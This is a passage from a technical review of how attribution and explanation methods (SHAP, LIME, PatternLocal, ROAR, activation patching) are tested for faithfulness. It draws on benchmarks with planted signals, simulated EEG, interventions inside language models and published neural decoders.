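The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The distractor $\rho$ is a random number unrelated to the label, and $\eta$ is noise that is correlated across pixels. The pattern $a$ puts the label into two blobs, in the upper left and lower left corners. The pattern $d$ puts the distractor into the upper left and upper right corners. The upper left corner therefore mixes signal and background, like electrode 1 in the earlier example, and the upper right has only background, like electrode 2.

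The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, from $\lambda_1 = 0$ to $0.08$. They trained linear classifiers on 800 of each dataset's images and tested them on the other 200. Classification accuracy was at chance with no signal and almost perfect at $\lambda_1 = 0.08$.

They scored the attributions in two ways. The first score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel gets more credit than a randomly chosen pixel without signal, so 0.5 is chance. For the second, they set a threshold that at least 90% of the pixels without signal fall below, and calculated what fraction of the pixels above it carry signal. They added this score because a classifier may use only some of the informative pixels, and a method shouldn't be penalized for leaving out the rest.

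Haufe's activation pattern scored almost perfectly at the highest signal strength, as did PatternNet, which extends the same idea to the units of a neural network. A version of SHAP that allows for correlations between pixels did moderately well, as did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the units. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs around one case, levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.6. So did permutation importance, which shuffles one pixel's values across images and counts the extra errors.

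Permutation importance did poorly, even though shuffling an input and rerunning the classifier is a fairly direct test of whether the classifier relies on that input. It assigned less importance to the lower left corner, which has signal without the distractor, than to the upper right, which has no signal. Wilming and colleagues suggest that such methods show how the classifier extracts the signal rather than where the signal is. Even the classifier's weights, which completely describe a linear classifier, assign substantial importance to the upper right corner, and the benchmark counts this as a mistake.

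Haufe's pattern, however, estimates $a$ in data of this form, so its high score was almost guaranteed. The ranking is much better evidence of which methods find information about the label than of which methods describe the classifier correctly.

### Non-linear tasks

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the design to tasks that a linear classifier mostly can't solve. They generated 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels for each task, and planted T-shaped and L-shaped blocks like those in the game Tetris:

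- In the linear task, an image has either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right.
- The multiplicative task uses the same positions, but the shape weakens the background beneath it instead of being added to it.
- In the rigid task, the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR task, every image has both shapes. In one class they are both bright or both dark, and in the other class one is bright and one is dark.

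The backgrounds were white noise, smoothed noise or photographs. In white noise, each pixel varies independently. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so pixels outside a shape carry information about the background inside it and can act as suppressors.

In the XOR task, no pixel is associated with the label on its own, as with the two contacts whose voltages together determined the button press. Clark and colleagues write that their set of correct pixels for this task matches the earlier requirement of an association, but no individual pixel meets that requirement. They can still count the pixels of both shapes as correct because they also accept inputs that are associated with the label by construction.

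One study tested sixteen attribution methods on three types of classifier. One score was the share of credit that fell on the planted shapes. Another, the earth mover's distance, measured how far the credit would have to move to match them. Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on white noise. No method was best in every test, and classifiers with similar accuracy often got quite different explanations.

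Clark and colleagues also scored some procedures that ignore the classifier. One was a Laplace filter, which highlights edges by comparing each pixel with its neighbours. On smoothed backgrounds, it beat nearly all attribution methods in both the rigid and XOR tasks. An edge filter would give the same map for a perfect classifier and for one with random weights, so it can't be faithful to either. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness unless the method also beats the filters.

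Smoothed noise may have been harder for the attribution methods because the classifiers used the pixels around the signal to help detect it. In the linear task, the linear classifier was right 89.7% of the time on white noise with a signal weight of 0.03, and 100% of the time on smoothed noise with a lower weight of 0.02. It probably used the surrounding pixels to estimate and subtract the background. If so, at least some of the credit that the benchmark counted as false accurately described what the classifier did.

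Clark and colleagues are aware of the objection, but they think tests of faithfulness may be circular and doubt that such tests can replace a check against the data. They acknowledge that a benchmark like theirs may be too strict and could lead someone to reject a method that is fit for its purpose.

### PatternLocal

Haufe's pattern gives one map for a linear decoder. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapted it to explain single predictions by non-linear ones. Their method, PatternLocal, has four steps:

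1. Simplify the input if it is large, for instance by grouping neighbouring pixels into patches (superpixels).
2. Fit a linear model to the decoder's behaviour around the case to be explained, using LIME, KernelSHAP or the gradient. Call its weights $w$.
3. Apply those weights to real training examples, which gives an output $\tilde y=w^\top x$ for each, and weight the examples by how close they are to the case.
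4. Measure how strongly each input varies with $\tilde y$ among the weighted examples.

The resulting pattern is

$$a=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\Pi[x,\tilde y]}{\mathrm{Var}_\Pi[\tilde y]+\lambda},$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the weighting by closeness and $\lambda$ shrinks the pattern to keep it stable when there are few nearby examples. If the decoder is linear, every example has equal weight and $\lambda$ is zero, this is Haufe's pattern. The fourth step uses the linear model's output instead of the true label, because the label would give an explanation of the task and not of the decoder.

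Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with three inputs:

$$x_1=s_1+d,\qquad x_2=s_2-d,\qquad x_3=d.$$

The label depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign, so the third input is a suppressor. A perfect decoder computes $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$, which equals $s_1s_2$, and takes the sign. In a case with $s_1=2$ and $s_2=1$, the gradient of that product is $(1,2,1)$, so the suppressor gets a quarter of the credit. If the three sources each have variance 1, multiplying the gradient by the covariances of the inputs gives

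$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&1\\-1&2&-1\\1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the suppressor's credit disappears.

The paper presents this result as holding for any weighting that depends only on distance, but the calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which apply only if the neighbourhood is very wide. If the sources are Gaussian and the weighting is a bell curve centred on the case with a standard deviation of 1, the suppressor keeps 10% of the credit. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the inputs within it become almost uncorrelated, and the pattern returns to the original $(1,2,1)$. PatternLocal therefore needs a wide neighbourhood to remove the suppressor, but widening it may bring in examples too far from the case for the linear model to describe the decoder well.

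In the benchmarks, Gjølbye and colleagues chose the width that best reproduced the planted answer on validation images. They tuned four settings for PatternLocal and one for LIME, while several of the other methods had none to tune. A neuroscientist can't tune a method this way on a real recording, because it has no planted answer.

The researchers used classifiers with at least 90% accuracy on the linear, XOR and rigid tasks from XAI-TRIS. PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods in the XOR and rigid tasks, though edge filters matched or beat it in the rigid task with smoothed noise. The researchers also held the signal in the XOR task constant while gradually replacing white noise with smoothed noise. The other methods got worse as the share of smoothed noise grew, but PatternLocal performed about the same. This is good evidence that PatternLocal works as designed on these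 images.

The results are less favourable on a benchmark with real brain scans. It uses MRI slices from healthy adults, each with three to five artificial lesions added, which are all compact in one class and all irregular in the other. Gjølbye and colleagues trained a network to classify 2,500 of these slices, then evaluated the explanations twice, first using all the credit and then using only scores above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. The table shows five of the nine methods, and lower values are better in every column. GradientSHAP, a member of the SHAP family, and integrated gradients both average gradients between a reference input and the actual one.

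| Method | Distance, all scores | Credit outside lesions, all scores | Distance, top scores | Credit outside lesions, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| GradientSHAP | 0.102 | 90% | 0.158 | 55% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |

With all scores included, PatternLocal did worse than every method except LIME, and worse than the edge filter. With only the top scores included, it had the smallest distance but still put more credit outside the lesions than GradientSHAP did. Some of that credit is unavoidable because PatternLocal scores whole patches, whose boundaries don't match the lesions. GradientSHAP's results also varied widely around their 55% average, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. Still, the paper's conclusion that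 PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks is hard to reconcile with its tables.

The method also needs plenty of training examples near the case being explained, and each input must represent the same thing in every example. That is reasonable for one patient's implant but would be a problem for a decoder trained on several patients, since their electrodes are in different places. Gjølbye and colleagues also applied PatternLocal to scalp recordings from people imagining movements. They describe the maps as physiologically plausible, which is encouraging but doesn't test faithfulness.

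### Simulated brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from the scalp. The skull and other tissues blur the signals, so each source in the brain reaches many electrodes. Simulation software can calculate what each electrode would record from a chosen source, then add noise.

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, used such software to simulate one-second recordings from 62 channels. They planted three kinds of difference between classes (timing, frequency and location) and trained a separate convolutional network for each. The timing task had four classes of 10,000 recordings each. One class had a positive deflection at about 60 milliseconds, and another had one at about 900 milliseconds. The other two had a negative deflection at about 500 milliseconds, from different groups of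 sources. The frequency task used bursts in four bands between 3 and 58 Hz, and the location task had two classes that differed in their pattern over the scalp.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Location (chance 50%) | Timing (chance 25%) | Frequency (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5 dB | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| −12 dB | 94.3% | 95.4% | 84.5% |
| −16 dB | 87.8% | 90.2% | 70.1% |
| −19 dB | 82.1% | 84.9% | 57.1% |
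| −23 dB | 71.7% | 73.7% | 42.0% |

The researchers compared twelve methods that work backwards through the network. For timing and frequency, they measured the share of credit that fell on the planted signal. For location, they instead compared the whole map of credit with the true map, because the simulated source reaches every electrode to some extent. They also tested whether each explanation depended on the network by recomputing it after training on shuffled labels and after randomising the network's weights.

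DeepLIFT was the most reliable method overall. It compares the network's activity with its activity for a reference input and divides the difference among the inputs. LRP was nearly as reliable. GradCAM, which scores positions in a late layer of the network, identified the signals' location very well unless the noise was strong, but identified their timing badly because the earlier layers had blurred the time axis.

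The plain gradient often found the planted signal too, but its map barely changed when Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal shuffled the labels or randomised the weights. Much of that map presumably reflects the structure of the recording, as an edge filter's output reflects the structure of an image. This is worrying because the gradient was the most common method in the 33 EEG papers with explanations that their literature search found.

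SHAP was not among the twelve methods, but in *EEG-PRISM*, Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman (2026) included DeepSHAP, which combines SHAP with DeepLIFT's way of passing credit backwards. They simulated 400 five-second recordings from 32 channels. Each had one source at a random place in the brain, and the class determined the source's frequency band: 1–8, 8–12, 13–30 or 30–100 Hz. They trained five networks, three of which other researchers had pretrained on large EEG datasets.

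The networks take in voltages over time, so the attributions at first refer to time points and channels. EEG-PRISM converts them into scores for frequencies and for places in the brain. The conversion relies on the fact that a recording is a weighted sum of its frequency components, and also of its sources. If the recording is $x=Wz$, and $A_j$ is the credit given to value $x_j$, component $z_i$ receives

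$$A_i^z=z_i\sum_j W_{ji}\frac{A_j}{x_j}.$$

DeepSHAP gave the most credit to the planted frequency band in at least 99.8% of cases. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients did so in 94% to 99.5%, depending on the network. To test location, the researchers divided the brain into five regions, so chance was 20%. DeepSHAP found the right region 60% to 64% of the time and integrated gradients 65% to 69%.

In this simulation, these figures are weak evidence about the networks. The formula multiplies each component's credit by $z_i$, the strength of that component in the recording, so when a recording contains one oscillation from one source, frequencies and places without activity get almost no credit, whatever the network does. An ordinary frequency spectrum would presumably also have identified the band. A comparison with such a spectrum, or with a network with randomised weights, would show how much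 the attribution adds.

Another problem with the location scores is that Shama and colleagues chose the source at random, independently of the class, so its location could not help the network predict the class. They consider their method's ability to locate sources unrelated to the class a strength. But someone who wants to know what a decoder relied on would prefer a method that credits a place only if the decoder uses activity from it.

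### Adding a signal to a real recording

Simulated noise is simpler than real brain activity. The artificial lesions partly avoid this problem because everything else in the scan is real. A researcher could similarly cut a patient's resting LFP recording into short stretches, label them at random and add a burst of high gamma at contact 12 to the stretches in one class. The overlap between contacts, the drift over time and the electrical interference would all be real.

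The labels must be random because many things differ between conditions in an ordinary experiment, and a decoder can use any of them. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) examined networks that used EEG to tell whether people were imagining moving the left or the right hand. The attributions for the networks that failed to generalise pointed mainly to electrodes near the eyes. The instructions had appeared on the left or right of the screen, so those networks may have been reading eye movements, and the researchers suspect that even the successful ones partly did. If someone added a signal to those recordings but kept the original labels, they could not tell whether attribution to electrodes near the eyes was an error. With random labels, eye movements differ between the classes only by chance, and a large enough sample makes that difference small.

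The experimenter also has to decide how far the planted burst spreads. A burst that appears only at contact 12 is easy to score but unrealistic, because neighbouring contacts would normally pick up some of it. If we add weaker copies to contacts 11 and 13, those contacts carry information too, and the correct answer again depends on which of the three the decoder uses.

### When the credit and the planted signal disagree

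Suppose we plant the same burst at contacts 12 and 13, and the trained decoder uses only contact 12. An attribution that credits only contact 12 is right about the decoder but loses points for missing half of the planted signal. An attribution that credits both contacts equally is wrong about the decoder but gets a perfect score because it finds the whole planted signal.

Scores that count only the credit outside the planted area don't penalise the first attribution, but they don't reveal the error in the second. The artificial lesions have the same problem. All the lesions in a slice belong to the same class, so a network could in principle use only one of them, and the earth mover's distance would then penalise a faithful explanation.

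The absence of a signal can be informative too. In the simulated timing task, a recording with no deflection at 900 milliseconds can't belong to the second class, and a network may well use that fact. XAI-TRIS allows for this in its linear task by counting the positions of both shapes as correct in every image. If only the planted deflection counts as correct, an attribution that credits the empty stretch is marked wrong even when the network did use it.

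Several checks help show whether the network or the attribution caused a mismatch. One is to confirm that nothing in the data besides the planted signal predicts the label. Wilming and colleagues did this by training new classifiers on their zero-signal datasets. These classifiers scored 50% on held-out images but 60% on the training images, which shows how much a classifier can appear to learn from noise alone.

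A stricter check is to remove the signal from the test recordings and rerun the decoder that was trained with it. The removal can be exact because the experimenter has the background without the signal. If accuracy falls to chance, the decoder needed the planted signal. If it doesn't, the decoder has found something else, and credit outside the planted area may be correct. The signal can also be removed from one contact at a time. In the example with two identical bursts, accuracy would fall when we removed the burst at contact 12 but not when we removed the one at contact 13.

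The decoder must also have learned the task. XAI-TRIS required at least 80% accuracy and scored only images that the classifiers got right. At the highest noise level in the simulated EEG, the network for frequency was right only 42% of the time, so a scattered attribution there could accurately reflect a poor decoder.

None of this rules out suppressors. In the two-electrode example, removing the signal $s$ leaves $d$ at both electrodes, so the decoder $x_1-x_2$ outputs zero on every trial. It can no longer predict the squeeze, but neither could a decoder that used only electrode 1. To detect the suppressor, we have to keep the signal and replace the background at electrode 2 with the background from another trial. The decoder then subtracts the wrong background, and its mean squared error rises from 0 to 2.

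## Tests that intervene on the trained network

We can also measure how much a trained decoder relies on an input or internal unit without planting a signal. We change that input or unit, run the decoder again and compare the outputs. The change is exact, leaves everything else as it was and is easy to undo, which is rarely true of a drug or a lesion.

### Deletion, retraining and randomisation

An early test of attributions deletes the inputs with the highest scores and measures how fast accuracy falls. If the attribution is faithful, accuracy should fall faster than when we delete inputs at random. But the model was not trained on inputs with parts missing, so accuracy may fall because such inputs are unusual rather than because they lack information.

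In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in a large set of photographs with a constant colour, and their classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier, trained on photographs with 90% of the pixels missing, reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the altered images being unlike those the first classifier was trained on.

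Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), a test that deletes the top-ranked inputs from all the training and test data, then trains a new model after each deletion and measures its accuracy. To check the idea, they made data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and ranked the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted useless inputs, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began deleting the informative inputs.

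In ROAR tests on photographs, rankings from the gradient, guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) and integrated gradients were no better than random ones. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), deleting the pixels that DeepSHAP ranked highest did not lower a retrained classifier's accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone.

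However, the retrained model is not the one we wanted to explain. In the earlier example, where electrode 3 copies electrode 2, we could delete electrode 2 from the decoder $x_1-x_2$, retrain, and get $x_1-x_3$, which is equally perfect. Someone using ROAR would conclude that electrode 2 was unimportant, although the original decoder depended on it completely. ROAR measures how much information remains after a deletion, not how much the original decoder relied on what was deleted. The same objection applies to *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021), which used ROAR on a decoder of scalp recordings, where the signals from neighbouring electrodes overlap heavily.

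ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before scoring them. Blurring can't add information about the classifier, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The likely reason is that blurring groups the deleted pixels into compact blocks, and deleting a block removes more of an object than deleting scattered pixels. When Song and colleagues deleted a random 90% of the pixels in photographs of birds, a retrained classifier was right 62% of the time if the missing pixels were scattered and 5% if they formed a rectangle.

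Randomisation checks test whether an attribution depends on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and separately trained networks on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same maps after they randomised the weights, while the maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM changed. Maps from integrated gradients still looked right, even though the correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation had dropped to about zero.

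The plain gradient passed this check on photographs but failed it on the simulated EEG described earlier. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that even guided backpropagation passes on some images with several objects. A pass is also weak evidence because a method can depend on the network and still be uninformative, as Sarpong and Commey note.

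Researchers still use all these tests, but a newer definition addresses the main weaknesses of both deletion and ROAR. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful if its scores predict the effects of interventions to within a set tolerance and the model's training included that kind of intervention. An engineer could satisfy the second condition by blanking random contacts while training a neural decoder. The decoder would then have been trained on inputs with blank contacts, so nobody would need to retrain it for the test. This doesn't help with a published decoder whose makers trained it only on complete recordings.

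### Interventions inside language models

Much recent work intervenes on a network's internal activity. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on one input and saves a component's activity, then runs it on another input and replaces that component's activity with the saved values. Unlike zeros or added noise, these are values the component actually produces, but they may never occur naturally alongside the rest of the network's activity.

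*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), contains the largest comparison so far, covering four language models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In one task, the model reads that Anna and Tom sat down and that Tom passed the salt to someone, and it should answer "Anna". The replacement activity comes from running the model on a second version of the sentence with different names.

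Each method under test scores the connections between the network's components. The researchers keep the top-scoring connections and patch all the others with activity from the second sentence. If $m$ is the strength of the model's preference for the right answer over the other sentence's answer, the faithfulness of the kept set $C$ is

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(N)-m(\emptyset)},$$

where $N$ is the whole network and $\emptyset$ is the network with every connection patched. A value of 1 means that the kept connections reproduce the model's normal preference. Mueller and colleagues repeat this while keeping anything from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and average the gap between $f$ and 1, so a lower result is better.

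On the names task, random scores gave a gap of 0.75 for GPT-2 Small and 0.74 for Llama. A method that uses integrated gradients to estimate the effect of patching reduced the gaps to 0.03 and 0.01. On difficult science questions, the same method left a gap of 0.22 for Llama. So attribution scores can predict the effects of interventions well, at least in models that are small compared with those companies now deploy. The comparison did not include SHAP.

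*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports modest improvements in a follow-up competition. One team found that some connections scored positive on one sample of a task and negative on another. Filtering out these connections matched or slightly improved on the best earlier results in several tests, but on multiple-choice questions it left a gap of 0.45 for Llama, compared with the 0.09 that a simpler method had left.

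### SHAP tested on GPT-2 Small

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) is the most direct comparison of SHAP with interventions inside a language model. They ran GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on single sentences from film reviews.

They scored features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a long list of features, most of which are zero at any moment. Researchers hope that each feature will have a clearer meaning than a single neuron. (In one of the MIB tests, though, interventions on such features did worse than interventions on neurons, with 70% against 82% of swaps having the predicted effect.)

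The autoencoder found 32,768 features in the seventh layer. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes, small models that use the features at the end of a sentence to predict whether the review is positive. The linear probe was right on 76% of held-out sentences, and the other, a small neural network, was right on 74%. The main tests used the 116 features that were active in at least 5% of sentences and had a non-zero weight in the linear probe.

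SHAP divided each probe's output among the features, and the researchers averaged each feature's values over 2,000 sentences to get its score. They then steered GPT-2 by increasing one feature at a time at the end of a sentence, and measured the change in how strongly GPT-2 favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The importance correlation compares the scores with these effects, ignoring signs. The direction correlation keeps the signs, so it tests whether features with positive scores push GPT-2 towards "wonderful".

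| Probe | Score | Importance correlation | Direction correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Small network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Small network | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Small network | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

After correction for the number of tests, the importance correlations of 0.256, 0.279 and 0.278 were statistically significant, as was the direction correlation of 0.410. SHAP therefore gave some indication of which features were important in GPT-2, but not of the direction of their effects.

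The failure on direction can be explained mathematically in the linear case. A SHAP value in a linear model is the feature's weight multiplied by its difference from the average, so a feature's score averaged over the 2,000 test sentences is $w_j(\bar x_j-\mu_j)$, where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average activity in the test sentences, and $\mu_j$ is its average activity in 100 background sentences. The background and test sentences came from a random split of one dataset, so $\bar x_j$ and $\mu_j$ differ only by chance, which makes the sign of the averaged score random too. The direction correlation would therefore be near zero even if the probe matched GPT-2 perfectly. The signs of the probe's weights don't depend on this chance difference, and the weights did predict direction.

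The importance scores are the absolute values of the same averages, so chance affects them too, and 0.256 may understate how well SHAP can perform. Taking absolute values before averaging, as Carver and colleagues did for sleep, prevents positive and negative values from cancelling out but discards their direction.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared SHAP values for single sentences with the effects of ablation (here, setting a feature to zero). Among the features active in a sentence, the direction correlation was 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the small network, compared with −0.311 and −0.438 for the averaged scores. They conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. That seems right, but the single-sentence scores also predict the effects of ablation poorly, and most of the gap comes from the negative correlations of the averaged scores.

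The three attribution methods agreed with one another much more closely than they agreed with GPT-2. For the small network, the correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Methods that use similar calculations on the same probe can agree even when their explanations of the network are wrong, though neuroscientists sometimes take agreement between methods as a sign that an explanation is correct.

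A further test used 100 pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. The researchers either deleted a sentence's only emotional word or added a short clause containing one. They tested whether SHAP gave more credit to the features whose activity had changed than to randomly chosen ones. The AUROC was 0.792 for additions but 0.520 for deletions, close to the chance level of 0.5.

Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion makes small changes to many features, which are hard to detect. Another possible reason is that deleting a word makes some features inactive, and inactive features tend to get low attribution scores. For additions, the averaged SHAP scores also reached 0.792, even though they are the same for every sentence, so a method may do well on this test partly by favouring features that are often active.

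### The probe and the model

The SHAP values in this experiment explain the probe's output, while the interventions measure effects on GPT-2's output. The probe learned to classify reviews and can use any feature associated with a positive review, even one that GPT-2 does not use to choose its next word. A low correlation can therefore mean that SHAP misdescribes the probe, or that SHAP describes the probe correctly but the probe works differently from GPT-2. To test whether SHAP is faithful to the probe, we would have to change a feature and rerun the probe.

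The probe is to GPT-2 what a neural decoder is to a brain. Xie and Al-Moubayed had exact control of each feature and thousands of repetitions, which a neuroscientist lacks, but they still could not tell from these correlations whether SHAP had explained the probe badly.

The experiment covers one small model, one layer and one task. It is also sensitive to the number of features. When the researchers repeated the steering test with ten random draws of 20 features, none of the 150 individual tests remained significant after correction. The average importance correlation for the linear probe was still 0.264, almost the same as with all 116 features, so the draws were probably too small to detect the correlation individually.

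### A brain-to-speech decoder

Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*, applied activation patching to a decoder that predicts the sound of speech from depth-electrode recordings of one person, who spoke sentences aloud, mouthed them silently or imagined saying them. The decoder has a convolutional layer with 64 channels, followed by a recurrent network that combines information over time. Its predictions correlated with the target sound at 0.752 for spoken sentences, 0.725 for imagined ones and 0.569 for mouthed ones.

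The researchers ran the decoder on an imagined sentence and replaced a whole layer's activity with the activity from the same sentence spoken aloud. The correlation rose to 0.954. The reverse swap lowered it to 0.177. They conclude that the internal activity from spoken sentences is sufficient and necessary for good decoding, and that the differences between the three kinds of speech lie mainly in the decoder rather than the recordings.

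These figures don't support that conclusion. Overwriting a whole layer prevents anything in the imagined recording from reaching the output, so the decoder should produce exactly what it produces for the spoken sentence, which scores 0.752. Some other difference between the measurements, perhaps in the sentences or the target sounds, must account for the 0.954.

The partial swaps are more informative. Maghsoudi and Mishra took 16 chosen channels of the 64 convolutional channels from the matching spoken sentence and the rest from a different one. The correlation was 0.666, compared with 0.564 when they kept a random block of 16, so the decoder seems to rely more on the chosen channels than on others. But the decoder reached 0.725 on imagined sentences with no intervention, so those channels are not sufficient for good decoding. Swapping single units had little effect, while swapping a group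 of the most influential ones helped until the group became too large.

These experiments don't show which contacts the decoder relied on, because each convolutional channel combines signals from many of them. To test SHAP scores for contacts, a researcher would replace the signal at one contact with that contact's signal from another trial and rerun the decoder.

### Simulated stimulation in CorText

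Bosch, Anthes and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation*, changed a decoder's inputs instead. Their decoder, CorText, describes what a person is looking at using functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen rather than electrical activity. Small networks convert each brain region's activity into a form that a language model, Llama 3.1, can process alongside a question.

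Bosch and colleagues tested CorText with what they call in-silico microstimulation. In one participant's recordings, they found the 1% of points on the cortex that responded most selectively to faces. When they raised the recorded activity at those points for 20 pictures without people, CorText mentioned people more often. Lowering it for 20 pictures with people had the opposite effect. Both effects grew with the size of the change.

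This is direct evidence that CorText relies on activity from face-selective cortex. Changing the same number of points elsewhere would show how specific that reliance is. Large changes may take the recordings outside the range of the training data.

Bosch and colleagues edited a finished recording rather than stimulating a brain, so their result is not evidence about the brain. Real current in face-selective cortex would also change activity in connected regions, so CorText would receive a different recording. The result would also have been the same if face-selective cortex merely received a copy of a decision made elsewhere. Bosch and colleagues fairly describe the experiment as a sanity check on the decoder.

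### Is ablation a ground truth?

The result of an ablation depends on what we put in place of the missing activity. In the two-electrode example, the decoder $x_1-x_2$ makes no errors until we replace the signal from electrode 2:

| Replacement for electrode 2 | Output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, which is also the best constant | $s+d$ | 1 |
| Its value $d'$ from a random trial | $s+d-d'$ | 2 |
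| The best guess given electrode 1, $x_1/2$ | $(s+d)/2$ | 0.5 |

All the figures are correct and describe the same decoder. The last replacement does the least damage because it fits the reading at electrode 1.

The choice of replacement activity also matters in language models. Mueller and colleagues scored GPT-2 Small's connections by the estimated effect of replacing their activity in different ways. On the names task, using activity from the sentence with different names left a gap of 0.03, while average activity left 0.29 and a learned constant left 0.30. They point out that the benchmark also replaces activity with that from the other sentence, which favours scores obtained the same way.

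Single ablations can also mislead when a network has backup pathways. In the seizure-alarm example, suppose both contacts show a spike. Silencing one changes nothing, because the other still triggers the alarm, but silencing both stops it. Single ablations would therefore give neither contact any credit. The Shapley value, computed against a baseline with no spikes, gives each contact half the credit, which seems a better description. If we used single ablations as the correct answer, we would mark the Shapley values as wrong.

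Language models can compensate for missing information in a similar way. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests attributions by removing the sentences that supposedly led to an answer. This does limited damage to the answer because the model can often write something plausible from what it learned in training.

Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a network they had trained to use a known set of connections, which served as the ground truth. They patched connections one at a time and ranked them by the exact effect. This ranking had an AUROC of 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random scores, while the best approximate method reached 0.81. They suggest that the slow exact method may have done poorly because it used fewer examples, and that the effects of ablating connections one at a time may not predict the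 effect of ablating several together.

Ablating units in combination accounts for units that compensate for each other's loss, and researchers have used such ablations to compute Shapley values for the units of a game-playing network. But interventional Shapley values for a decoder's inputs already average the effects of replacing those inputs in combination. If the values are calculated exactly, comparing them with the same replacements checks only the arithmetic. The comparison is informative when the values are approximations, or when someone uses them to predict the effect of a different intervention. A brain manipulation is a different intervention because a drug or a current can alter many recorded signals at once in ways that no replacement rule imitates.

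## Published decoders checked only against known anatomy

Studies that present a new neural decoder often include an attribution but don't test it. Instead, the researchers compare it with what they already know about the brain and treat a match as support. The five studies below all do this to some extent, and none manipulated the brain.

Three of the five used electrodes inside the skull. Zou, Gamez and colleagues (2025), in *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human*, recorded from two 96-electrode arrays in the cortex of a man with all four limbs paralysed. From California, he steered a car in Michigan at up to 4 miles per hour. Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty (2025), in *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications*, used the firing of single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region involved in judging value,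 as two monkeys chose between juice rewards. Carver and colleagues recorded LFPs from the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, in ten people with Parkinson's disease.

The other two studies used calcium imaging, which films neurons containing a fluorescent protein that brightens when they are active. In *End-to-end deep learning approach to mouse behavior classification*, Ajioka, Nakai and colleagues (2024) filmed most of the upper surface of the cortex in five mice on a treadmill. In *NLP4Neuro*, Morra, Fouke and colleagues (2025) filmed neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain of zebrafish larvae watching moving patterns.

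| Study | Decoder and what it predicts | Accuracy | Attribution | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Feature-extracting network and linear model; cursor movement for steering and speed | Driving score of 0.94 out of 1 on an obstacle course | Shapley values | Motor cortex (64%, against 36% for parietal cortex) |
| Rouse and colleagues | Transformer network; which item the monkey chooses | Over 70% (chance 50%) | SHAP, estimated from gradients | Activity more than 0.2 seconds after the monkey saw the second item |
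| Carver and colleagues | Network with two hidden layers; sleep stage (four classes) | 86% | SHAP | High beta and low gamma |
| Ajioka and colleagues | Recurrent network; running or resting | AUROC of 0.974 | DeepSHAP | Limb areas of somatosensory cortex |
| Morra and colleagues | DeepSeek Coder-7b, a language model; tail movement | Correlation of 0.08 to 0.10 | Gradient × activity | Pretectum, a region that responds to visual motion |

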